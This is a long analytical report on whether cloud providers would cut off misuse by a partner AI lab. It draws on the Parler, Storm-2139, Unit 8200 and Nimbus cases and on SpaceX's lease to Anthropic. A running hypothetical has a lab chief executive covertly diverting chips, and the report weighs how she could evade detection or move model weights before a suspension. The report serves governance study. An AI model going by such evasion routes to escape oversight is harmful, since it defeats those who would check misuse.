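A quiet settlement appeals to a compute owner with a $210 billion stake to protect, but the owner may behave quite differently toward a customer it can do without. In January 2021 Amazon took Parler, a social network with some 15 million accounts, offline on little more than a day's notice. Four years later Microsoft publicized a lawsuit against Storm-2139, a group that was selling access to its AI services through stolen credentials. Both companies acted openly, and a judge sided with each of them.

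### Amazon cuts off Parler

Parler was a social network for people who found the rules on Twitter and Facebook too strict, many of them supporters of President Donald Trump. It reviewed posts only after users complained about them. Since June 2018 it had run on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, under the standard terms any customer accepts when opening an account.

Amazon Web Services (2021) said in its court filing that the first reports of violent posts on Parler came in mid-November 2020. On 17 November it sent Parler two examples and asked whether they broke Parler's own rules. Parler replied two days later that it had passed one of them to its regular contact for investigation. Over the next seven weeks Amazon sent more than 100 further examples, including calls to assassinate politicians, shoot police officers and kill Black and Jewish people.

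On 6 January 2021 Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Amazon spoke to Parler's executives on 8 and 9 January and learned that Parler had a backlog of 26,000 reported posts and planned to rely mostly on volunteers to moderate posts. On the evening of 9 January Amazon emailed Parler to say it would suspend its account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, which left Parler just under 31 hours to find another host.

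Parler's chief executive described a much friendlier relationship. Matze (2021), in *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion*, swore that Amazon had known from the start how Parler moderated posts and had never objected before 8 January. He said Amazon had offered Parler finance through a start-up programme in September and was still trying to sell it more services in mid-December. He attached an email of 16 December in which an Amazon account manager sympathised about abuse reports and wrote that he was "definitely in this journey with you". Parler went further in its *Complaint* (2021), filed that March, alleging that Amazon had told it on 7 January, the day after the riot, to consider the latest complaint resolved.

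According to Parler's complaint, Amazon sent 75 of the examples on 8 January and another 33 on 9 January. If that is right, most of the hundred or so posts that Amazon cited reached Parler in those final two days, and for the seven weeks before that Amazon had handled death threats as a fairly routine customer service matter.

By 9 January, Twitter and Facebook had banned Trump, Google and Apple had dropped Parler's app, and a congressman had publicly asked Amazon to deny Parler service. Parler concluded that Amazon's real motives were political and commercial, since Amazon had signed a large contract with Twitter in December. A simpler explanation is that the riot made the threats look credible and inaction look terrible. In terms of the decision rule for Anthropic's investors, the riot raised both the chance that the suspicion was right and how bad it would be to have kept quiet. On either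 account, the posts alone were not enough to make Amazon act.

### A contract that let Amazon decide

Parler sued on 11 January, within hours of going offline. It cited a clause that lets either side end the contract over a serious breach only if the other side has failed to fix the breach within 30 days. But the next clause lets Amazon end the contract immediately whenever it has the right to suspend the customer, and it has that right whenever it determines that the customer is in breach. Customers must also ensure that their users obey Amazon's acceptable use policy, which forbids illegal or harmful uses, so one violent post could be enough for Amazon to end the contract.

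The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) explains why Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to make Amazon restore service to Parler. She found that Parler's contract claim would probably fail because Parler had not denied that posts on its site broke Amazon's policy. She called its evidence that Amazon conspired with Twitter "dwindlingly slight". Being driven out of business can count as irreparable harm, but Parler had admitted that money could compensate for much of its loss. She also saw no public interest in forcing Amazon to host calls for violence two weeks after the Capitol riot.

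Rothstein ruled early in the case, before either side could demand the other's documents, and she did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler later sued in a state court, arguing that her reading made the 30-day clause worthless because Amazon would never need to use it. That argument is reasonable, and it shows how strong the provider's right to suspend a customer is under standard cloud terms.

Larger customers usually get better terms. CloudPundit's *Terms of Service* (2021), a post on a cloud industry blog, says that terms accepted with a click normally give customers no time to fix a breach, while Amazon's standard agreement for large businesses gives them 30 days. A partner lab can bargain for more. In the scenario of the chief executive with 20,000 chips, if Amazon noticed her project after two weeks and had to wait 30 days, the project would finish before Amazon could act, unless another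 clause allowed an emergency suspension.

Neither Rothstein's order nor Matze's statement says how much Parler paid Amazon, but Amazon could plainly do without the money. Parler put the cloud division's annual revenue at tens of billions of dollars, so a bill of $1 million a month would have been less than 0.1% of the total. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon averages about 900 times that hypothetical bill.

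The cut-off hurt Parler far more than it hurt Amazon. Matze listed other suppliers that left Parler in the following days, including its payment processor and the messaging service its moderators used. Fortune (2021) reported that Parler returned in February with a small hosting company called SkySilk. In CloudPundit's view, renting from several clouds would not have saved Parler, because the large providers enforce much the same policies. If one cloud provider dropped a lab accused of plotting against an election, the lab's other providers might drop it too, provided they believed the accusation.

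### Microsoft sues the people behind stolen AI access

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a loose international group that sold access to AI services it had no right to use. According to Microsoft's court complaint, the company discovered in July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software, to generate content that broke its rules. The keys, stolen from paying customers, gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells the use of OpenAI's models. The group built tools that used the keys and supplied these tools to others, who made fake sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

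In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and it announced the case in January 2025. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which helped the company gather evidence and disrupt the service. Members of the group began to guess in their chat channels which of them Microsoft had found, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

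In February Microsoft amended the complaint to name four alleged developers of the tools, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer suspects to the police in several countries.

The Storm-2139 case is closer to insider misuse than Parler is, because people were using powerful AI in forbidden ways. But Microsoft ran the models itself, so it handled every prompt and answer and could check them for abuse. A compute owner that only rents chips to a lab can't do this. The legitimate account holders were also on Microsoft's side, because the group had stolen from them. In the insider scenario, the account holder is the lab, which the suspect runs.

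### Four differences from a partner lab

| | Parler | Storm-2139 | The chief executive in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake for the compute owner | One small customer's bill | Nothing: the group used other people's accounts | Billions of dollars a year in rent, plus fees from reselling the lab's models |
| Shares held by the owner | None known, though Amazon had offered finance | None | A large stake, such as Amazon's 14.6 per cent of Anthropic |
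| Visible without reading private content? | Yes, anyone could read the posts | Partly: Microsoft ran the service and could check what it produced | Barely: usage records show inference but not its purpose |
| Harm to the owner itself | Damage to its reputation and threats against its staff | Stolen service and robbed customers | Little, unless the project succeeds or becomes public |

All four differences made it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to act, which limits what anyone can learn from the two cases. If Amazon had tolerated a small customer and cut off a large one for similar conduct, that would be some evidence of how much money matters. As it is, nobody can tell whether Amazon acted because Parler was small, because the posts were public or because the riot had frightened Amazon's managers. Microsoft's action against a military customer is more informative because that customer was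 harder to give up.

Some Parler users targeted Amazon itself. One post that Amazon had flagged called for the death of its founder, Jeff Bezos. In Amazon Web Services' *Declaration of (Amazon Executive 1) in Opposition to Parler's Motion* (2021), an unnamed executive testified that Parler users threatened delivery drivers, company buildings and executives after the suspension notice, and that he or she feared for colleagues' safety. By contrast, an AI lab's chief executive who quietly profiled voters would not be threatening anyone at the cloud company.

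### Do these cases show that cloud companies will enforce their terms?

The cases can also be read more hopefully. Amazon shut down Parler, a large service, in little over a day, and a judge declined to stop it. The clauses Amazon relied on apply to customers of any size. CloudPundit describes acceptable use policies as normally ironclad, with exemptions very hard to get even for businesses that negotiate the rest of their contract. If a lab is bound by similar wording, a plot to corrupt elections would break it at least as clearly as Parler's users did.

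The two companies also did more than their immediate interests required. Amazon prefers to stay out of political disputes and rarely cuts off customers over what they publish, as TechCentral notes. Dropping Parler put it in the middle of a bitter national dispute. The NZ Herald reports that Amazon had earlier cut off WikiLeaks after the site published classified US documents. Microsoft could have just cancelled the stolen keys, but it spent months tracing people on three continents and took them to court.

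These cases are good evidence that cloud companies have the legal and technical means to act against misuse, and that they sometimes do. They are weaker evidence that the companies would act quickly. Amazon's 31 hours came at the end of 53 days in which it had known about violent posts that anyone could read. Microsoft sued about five months after its discovery. The chief executive needs only six weeks, and her project would cause no public outrage that might speed up a response until it was over.

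The history of spam casts doubt on another assumption of the hopeful reading, that a company will apply the same terms to a customer it needs. In the mid-1990s, according to CloudPundit, some spammers paid on time and bought a lot of bandwidth. Internet providers wrote policies against spam but took years to enforce them consistently, partly because some needed the revenue. They became stricter once the networks that supplied their own connections put pressure on them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no such supplier to put pressure on them over a partner lab.

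Cutting off a lab would also do more damage than cutting off Parler did. Techdirt's *A Few More Thoughts On The Total Deplatforming Of Parler* points out that Amazon's only real option was to remove the entire service, because a hosting company cannot moderate as finely as the site it hosts. Parler's users could go back to Twitter, but many of a lab's customers are also customers of the cloud company.

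A lab would also be much harder to beat in court. Parler accused Amazon of helping Twitter, a rival that did not yet run its main service on Amazon's machines, and Rothstein found no evidence of an agreement between the two companies. A lab could more plausibly accuse the hyperscaler of sabotaging a competitor. Most importantly, Parler never disputed that the posts broke the rules, whereas the lab's chief executive would deny any violation, and the hyperscaler's main evidence would be a chart showing that 20,000 chips had switched from training to inference.

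## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit, and the Nimbus contract

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense without reading anything the unit had stored. It acted on evidence roughly like a chart of chip activity, which sounds like thin grounds for cutting off a customer. Unlike Parler, the unit was a customer Microsoft had spent years cultivating.

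### An archive of phone calls in the Netherlands

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence agency, roughly the counterpart of the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

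According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the project began in late 2021, when Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Sariel wanted to store the calls of millions of people, but the unit's own servers only had room for those of the tens of thousands it regarded as suspects. Microsoft engineers and the unit, in daily contact, then worked on a separate, customised area of Azure. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have been phone calls, because dozens of army units used Azure. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a later Guardian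 article, puts the call archive alone at up to 8,000 terabytes.

Three intelligence sources said the military had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied ever working with Microsoft on storing or processing data, a denial that is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

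In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $900 million would be $180 million a year, about a fortieth of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Microsoft. The unit was a valuable customer for a sales team but a small part of Microsoft's business, and Microsoft owned no share of it. On financial grounds alone, Microsoft could give up the unit much more easily than a partner lab.

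### The review that missed it

Microsoft had looked into the Israeli military's use of its products only months earlier. It was responding to employee protests and an Associated Press report on the partnership in early 2025. The company carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding. After interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

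Microsoft acknowledged in the announcement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But neither limit explains how the review missed the call archive, which was on Microsoft's own servers.

More likely, the reviewers relied on people who had reasons to keep quiet. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*, reported that senior executives came to fear that some staff in Israel had concealed what they knew. Some of the engineers on the project were veterans of Unit 8200. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft staff were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but could easily guess once the unit told them it had run out of room for audio files. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank,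 wrote in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has not publicly accused any employee of lying.

A cloud company with doubts about a partner lab could easily make the same mistake. It would start by asking its own engineers who work alongside the lab's staff, because they understand the systems and know whom to call. But these engineers may also have signed secrecy agreements with the lab, hope to work there, or owe their last promotion to the account, so their assurance that nothing is wrong would be less reliable than it seems.

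### Fifty days from article to cut-off

Nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and that the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations".

Meanwhile, No Azure for Apartheid, a group that included current and former employees, kept pressing Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military. In May an engineer had interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. On 26 August police arrested seven people who had occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025). FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees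 arrested during pro-Palestine protest* reports 25 arrests in eight days and four dismissals. In July, 60 investors with $80 million of Microsoft stock had also asked the company to re-examine how it deals with customers who misuse its AI.

On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Smith told employees in an email that Microsoft had disabled certain services to a unit of the ministry, and explained why. Microsoft also published the email as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, without opening any of the ministry's files. In those records they found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including information on how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and on its use of AI services.

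These records became useful only after the Guardian had told Microsoft what to look for. A large volume of storage in the Netherlands could hold an archive of phone calls, but it could also hold satellite images or backups of army payrolls. Once the newspaper had named the unit, the country and the type of data, reviewers could check whether the bills and emails matched the allegation, although a match would only make it more likely, not prove it.

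According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company then gave the ministry a chance to provide information showing that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft could act without proving what was in the files because it had a well-founded suspicion, a rule that the suspected use would break, and a customer that had not shown it was complying.

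A compute owner could investigate the chief executive's use of 20,000 chips in the same way, without reading any prompts. It could compare the chips' switch from training to inference with its own emails about the lab's plans, then ask the lab's independent directors to show what the chips were doing. But somebody would first have to give the owner a reason to ask, and the request would have force only if the owner could suspend service when the answer was poor.

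Microsoft's public finding was cautious. Sources told the Guardian that the company had informed Israeli officials of a breach of its terms. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, report that the document the newspaper saw had milder wording, which was that Microsoft had found evidence that "supports elements of" the reporting. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that the review did not establish what the military had stored or how it had used the data.

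### Privacy as a reason not to look

Smith based the review on the principles that Microsoft does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians and does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Smith was right about the phone calls, because Microsoft could not have listened to them without breaking its privacy commitments. But Microsoft acted on evidence from its own bills, documents and messages, which those commitments did not cover. It already had at least some of that evidence in May, when it announced that it had found nothing. The commitments therefore cannot fully explain why Microsoft discovered the project only through a newspaper's reporting, when its own engineers had helped to build it.

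The best defence of Microsoft is that many of its customers have large storage bills, and it has no reason to suspect most of them. Investigating every unusual bill would waste enormous effort and alarm innocent customers. The promise not to read content is also worth defending, because hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties keep sensitive files in the cloud. If a company opened files whenever it felt uneasy, governments would soon ask it to open them more often.

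This defence is less persuasive because Microsoft knew that Unit 8200 was an intelligence agency and had assigned a dedicated team to it. By the time of the May review, the company had also heard accusations that the Israeli military was misusing its products. It could have kept its promise not to read a customer's files and still compared the ministry's bills with its own correspondence about what the storage was for, and questioned the engineers in Israel more sceptically. But "we can't see what our customers do" is an easy answer to give, and most people who hear it will assume that the company had no way of finding out.

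A cloud company that hosts and part-owns an AI lab could also cite customer privacy to explain why it hadn't noticed a private project run by the lab's chief executive. The excuse would be less justified than Microsoft's, because an investor can know far more about its customer. A sensible investigator would ask what the company's usage records showed and whether anyone had compared them with what its investment team knew.

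### What staff and reporters each contributed

The protesters deserve some credit for the cut-off. Their complaints helped bring about the May review and made it embarrassing for Microsoft to leave the Guardian's allegations unanswered. But months of protest had ended in a statement that cleared the customer. IHRB concludes that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than criticism from its own staff.

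The reporters added detail, some of it from inside Microsoft. Their 11 sources included people from the company, and the leaked documents were Microsoft's own. Employees therefore seem to have had more effect as sources than as demonstrators. The company can answer a demonstrator's accusation of complicity in war crimes by saying it has found no evidence, but it is much harder to dismiss a source who supplies the location of the servers and the number of terabytes.

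Microsoft's treatment of the protesters may also have discouraged quieter colleagues from raising concerns. Common Dreams, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company asked the FBI for intelligence on protesters and deleted internal emails containing protest details and words such as "Gaza". Microsoft said it had dismissed the workers arrested in Smith's office for serious breaches of company policy. Occupying a president's office would get people fired almost anywhere, but an engineer with doubts about a large customer would still have noticed how the company treated the protesters.

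Reporters would find it harder to uncover the chief executive's project at the lab. Many people knew about the call archive over more than three years, including intelligence officers, executives and a team of engineers, while the chief executive has two aides and needs six weeks. The hyperscaler's staff might see a change in power draw, but no newspaper would print a story about that alone. The hyperscaler's silence would therefore be less likely to come to light, which makes staying silent less risky.

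### What the unit lost

Microsoft ended only specific subscriptions for one unit, and the rest of the Israeli military kept its Microsoft services, including help with cybersecurity. Davies and Abraham call it the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

The cut-off also came too late to separate the unit from its data. The Guardian's sources said that the unit moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the article in early August and planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the military did not respond to the newspaper's questions about this. *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* (Fabian) quotes unnamed military officials who said that the unit had backed everything up beforehand and lost no information. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals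 Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that officials also told Israeli newspapers that the military's capabilities had not been damaged.

Military officials would probably say this whether or not it was true. A commentary on the episode from the Israel Democracy Institute warns that a foreign company's compliance team could now switch off Israel's intelligence systems. The two accounts are compatible, because the unit may have lost very little this time but still discovered that it depended on a supplier it could not control.

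The unit escaped most of the damage because it had plenty of warning. It learned from the article that Microsoft would soon be asking questions, and the announcement of 15 August confirmed this. A chief executive with the same warning could move a model faster, because it takes up much less room than an archive of phone calls. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 4 terabytes, a two-thousandth of the Guardian's upper figure for the archive. She would still need chips wherever she moved it, but a lab that rents from several clouds already has them.

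The cut-off worked for Microsoft, which stopped supplying a service it had concluded it should not supply. It did much less for the people whose calls the unit had recorded, because the recordings apparently still existed elsewhere. A compute owner that drops a lab could likewise end its own involvement while the misuse continued. To do more, it would have to tell someone with authority over the lab, or at least warn the lab's other suppliers.

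### What Microsoft changed afterwards

In November 2025 Microsoft gave employees a new channel, Trusted Technology Review, for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology. They can report anonymously, and the company's rule against retaliation applies. Smith also promised stricter checks before Microsoft signs contracts that raise human rights questions, GeekWire reported.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, would step down after four years. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises the growth under his leadership and says that he is moving on to a new career in technology and AI. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, published by the Israeli business newspaper Globes and based largely on unnamed sources, says that he left after investigators from headquarters examined how the subsidiary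 worked with the Defense Ministry, including claims that local managers had not been fully open about it. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli business under its French one. Microsoft declined to respond to the Globes report.

Globes also suggests a motive beyond ethics. Because the servers were in Europe, the military's use of them could put Microsoft at legal risk under European privacy law. A hyperscaler hosting a chief executive's political project might not face a legal risk of its own until someone exposed the project.

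In June 2026 Microsoft published its final summary of the affair. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The summary does not mention the departures in Israel, but it lists five improvements:

- better review of national security contracts before signing
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances in some foreign countries
- periodic review of how its policies apply as circumstances change
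- more guidance for staff on acceptable use
- the new reporting channel.

The item on security clearances may matter most when a large customer has secrets. An employee who holds a foreign government's clearance may feel unable to tell company headquarters what he has seen, and may be breaking the law if he does. AI labs ask partners' engineers to sign confidentiality agreements, which could have a similar but weaker effect. The new channel would help in both cases if employees trusted it.

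None of the five improvements commits Microsoft to checking customers' usage records against what those customers say they are doing. The company promises to re-examine what should trigger a closer look, which could lead to such a check, but the summary gives no details. For now, the changes mainly make it easier for people to report misuse to Microsoft, and do less to help the company find it on its own.

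Some shareholders consider this inadequate. IPJC (2026), a faith-based peace and justice group, emphasises in a shareholder proposal that the Guardian found the misuse, which Microsoft's own human rights checks had missed. A proposal for a report on whether those checks work won more than 26 per cent of the vote in 2025. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that the lead filer and 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million of stock, have brought the proposal back for the annual meeting on 8 December 2026. Their holding is a tiny fraction of Microsoft's shares, but a board would find it hard to ignore a vote above a quarter.

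### Nimbus: protection agreed in advance

Microsoft had the right to act because its contract with the ministry was a standard commercial one, with the usual rules on acceptable use. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up much of that right when they signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. Microsoft had also competed for that contract and lost in 2021.

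In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting the Israeli government's use of their services, even if that use breaks the companies' normal terms. They based this on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. If the reporting is accurate, neither company could have restricted Unit 8200's access the way Microsoft did a month earlier.

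The other striking term deals with secret legal orders. A foreign court can make a cloud company hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. According to the version of the report that The Wire republished, Israel wanted to learn of such orders anyway, so the company would pay the Israeli government a four-digit sum in shekels, made up of the foreign country's dialling code followed by zeros. An order from the United States (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one from the Netherlands (+31) a payment of 3,100. The contract reportedly calls these payments "special compensation".

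Both companies deny that they evade the law. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its duty to keep binding legal orders confidential. Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations in the US or any other country was categorically wrong, and noted that the documents a government issues to invite bids are not the final contract. It also maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless, and would not disclose the commercial terms. There is no public evidence that either company ever sent a coded payment.

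Google's position on its terms of service does not fully settle whether it could suspend service, because a contract can require a customer to obey the usual rules and also forbid the supplier to cut it off for breaking them. The supplier would then have to complain, negotiate or sue while the service kept running. Only the full text of the signed contract could show whether Nimbus works this way. Globes reports a belief in Israel that Google and Amazon accepted protections that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally, but it does not say who holds that belief.

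Israeli officials had good reason to want such protection. In a 2022 legal opinion described by +972 Magazine, the Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. After the cut-off, Israel's defence computing units reportedly moved much of their cloud infrastructure from Microsoft to Amazon and Google. Globes expects the Defence Ministry to renew its contract with Microsoft at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mostly for simple software. If these reports are right, Microsoft lost business after enforcing its rules to two companies that had reportedly agreed not to enforce theirs.

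Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks a cloud company may be one of the few outsiders able to restrain security agencies when courts defer to them and internal watchdogs are weak. Lawyers call such a company a gatekeeper, meaning a private firm that could report wrongdoing or stop it by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. But Berger also thinks that a company holding a state's sensitive data should be extremely careful before it cuts off access, and that frequent cut-offs would lead governments to avoid private suppliers. He suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in these decisions.

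### Could a lab have bought the same terms?

Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, more than 90 times the reported value of Nimbus, which two companies share. If a government could get a ban on suspending its service with a $1.2 billion contract, a frontier lab could plausibly get one too.

The lab would also have legitimate reasons to ask for such a clause. Its cloud companies sell rival models, and any of them might be tempted to find a breach of the rules when it suited them. Banks and hospitals that build on the lab's models want to know that a cloud company will not cut off the service because of a newspaper article. A board that approved the clause would probably see it as protection against a competitor. The clause would also protect the chief executive's private project, without her having asked for it.

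Such a clause could greatly raise the cost of acting on a suspicion. If the contract in the invented example for Anthropic's investors added $20 billion in damages for any suspension, justified or not, silence would be cheaper for the owner unless it put the chance of a plot above 51 per cent, up from 26 per cent without the clause.

The clause banning suspension would matter less if the compute owner had firm proof of a crime, because courts in most countries are reluctant to punish a company for refusing to help a customer break the law. But a compute owner would rarely have such proof in time. A ban on suspension matters most when the only evidence is a pattern in the usage records and an unsatisfactory answer from the customer.

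A covert signal about legal orders would be dangerous for a different reason. If prosecutors secretly ordered the hyperscaler to preserve the records of the 20,000 chips, a coded payment to the lab would warn the chief executive that they were investigating. Cloud companies also commonly promise to tell customers about official demands for their data when the law permits. Such a notice could alert her too if the prosecutors forgot to obtain a gag order, or if it went to a manager who reports to her.

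No public lab contract is known to contain either of the reported Nimbus terms. This is weak reassurance, because a ban on suspension would normally appear in a cloud-hosting contract, and Anthropic's filing did not include its hosting contract. The known exit terms are compatible with either a strong right to suspend service or no such right. Lab contracts are much more likely to include a promise of privacy, since Smith described privacy as something Microsoft owes its customers in general. A contract could protect a lab from a rival's sabotage without shielding the lab's own leaders if it allowed suspension for suspected misuse but required the cloud company to take its evidence to an independent director first.

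## SpaceX's claimed right to take computing power back from Anthropic

Anthropic rents chips from a direct competitor that claims the right to take them back. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the data centre. It had absorbed his AI lab xAI three months earlier and now makes the Grok models. Soon after the announcement, Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". No other compute owner is known to have made such a claim about a frontier lab.

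*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the posts. In one of them, Musk said he had vetted Anthropic by spending a lot of time with its senior people the previous week, and that they had impressed him. This is a poor test for insider misuse, because a lab's senior people are the most likely culprits, and the chief executive in the scenario would probably have impressed him too.

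### What is on paper

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the right Musk claimed did not appear in the press release, and that it is unclear whether the contract contains it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) describe in *Anthropic and SpaceX* how SpaceX kept the contract private. On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreements with its prospectus. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. It said either side could leave on 90 days' notice and other customers would readily take the chips.

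SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a public summary of the deal's terms, covering the price, the notice period, Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, and SpaceX's freedom to take capacity back for its own projects. It also shows that the deal had grown to about 325,000 chips, some in the newer Colossus 2. The summary includes no term about misuse or harm to humanity.

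This omission is weak evidence, since a prospectus summarises what matters to investors. Cloud contracts usually include rules on acceptable use, like those Amazon enforced against Parler, and SpaceX's contract probably has some too. A clause about humanity would be more surprising. In late May, Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for a short lease because it might need the chips back if computing power became scarce. He did not mention safety in that explanation. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* also quotes his promise of a "reasonable off-ramp".

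The exit terms are better documented, and they have changed. SpaceX's first public filing, on 20 May, mentioned only the 90 days' notice. The amended version of 1 June added an initial three-month period during which neither side could give notice. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' documents and found that Anthropic's October filing described a much larger deal with a later exit.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
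|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25bn | About $3.1bn once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December |
| Total, if the deal runs its course | About $45bn | Up to $120.5bn |
| First date for notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice, for either side | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

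SpaceX therefore gave up several months of freedom to leave in return for about two and a half times the monthly rent. As of early December 2026, neither company can yet give notice under either agreement. If SpaceX discovered today that someone at Anthropic was misusing its chips, it could not use the no-fault exit until January.

### Leaving without a reason, or suspending for one

A no-fault exit lets a compute owner end a contract without accusing anyone or proving anything, but it is slow. Suppose the chief executive's 20,000 chips are in Colossus, the initial period has expired, and SpaceX becomes suspicious and gives notice on the first day of her project. The project takes six weeks, so she finishes 48 days before SpaceX shuts off the chips.

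An owner with a right to suspend service for misuse could stop her the same day, but the contract would have to define misuse, specify how much evidence the owner needs and name somebody to judge it. Musk's post does none of this. It refers to what Anthropic's AI does, which might not include what a person does with it, and rigging one country's legislature may not count as harming "humanity". Willison assumes that Musk himself would decide, and calls this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk might well read his own wording broadly, since according to Roytburg he wrote in February that Anthropic hated Western civilisation.

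SpaceX also physically controls the buildings. It could cut the power and argue about the contract afterwards, and a court might take months to decide who was right. Anthropic's main protection is the prospect of damages, which would not keep Claude running in the meantime.

The no-fault exit may be more useful as a threat. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, about half its computing bill. SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that SpaceX supplies a large part of Anthropic's computing. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, but much of that won't arrive until after SpaceX can give notice.

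In spring 2027, SpaceX could ask Anthropic's independent directors what a block of chips was being used for and say it would give notice if the answer was unsatisfactory. It would not need to prove a breach. The directors would have a strong reason to find out, even if the formal deadline would come too late to stop a six-week project.

Unfortunately, SpaceX could use the same threat for any other purpose, such as demanding more rent or early access to a model. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk as saying that the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. If SpaceX did give notice, outsiders could not tell whether it had found a plot, wanted better terms or needed the chips for Grok. Prosecutors and the lab's other suppliers would learn nothing from the notice, and the chief executive could move her model to one of those suppliers.

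### Rent as a reason to hold back

SpaceX had good commercial reasons to find a tenant. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports an estimate that it was using only 11 per cent of its chips' potential just before it planned to sell shares to the public. Colossus 1 was also awkward to use for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX had struggled with delays in the links to its other sites and with a mixture of chip generations. SpaceX might therefore have little use for Colossus 1 if it took it back, though the newer chips in Colossus 2 would be more useful.

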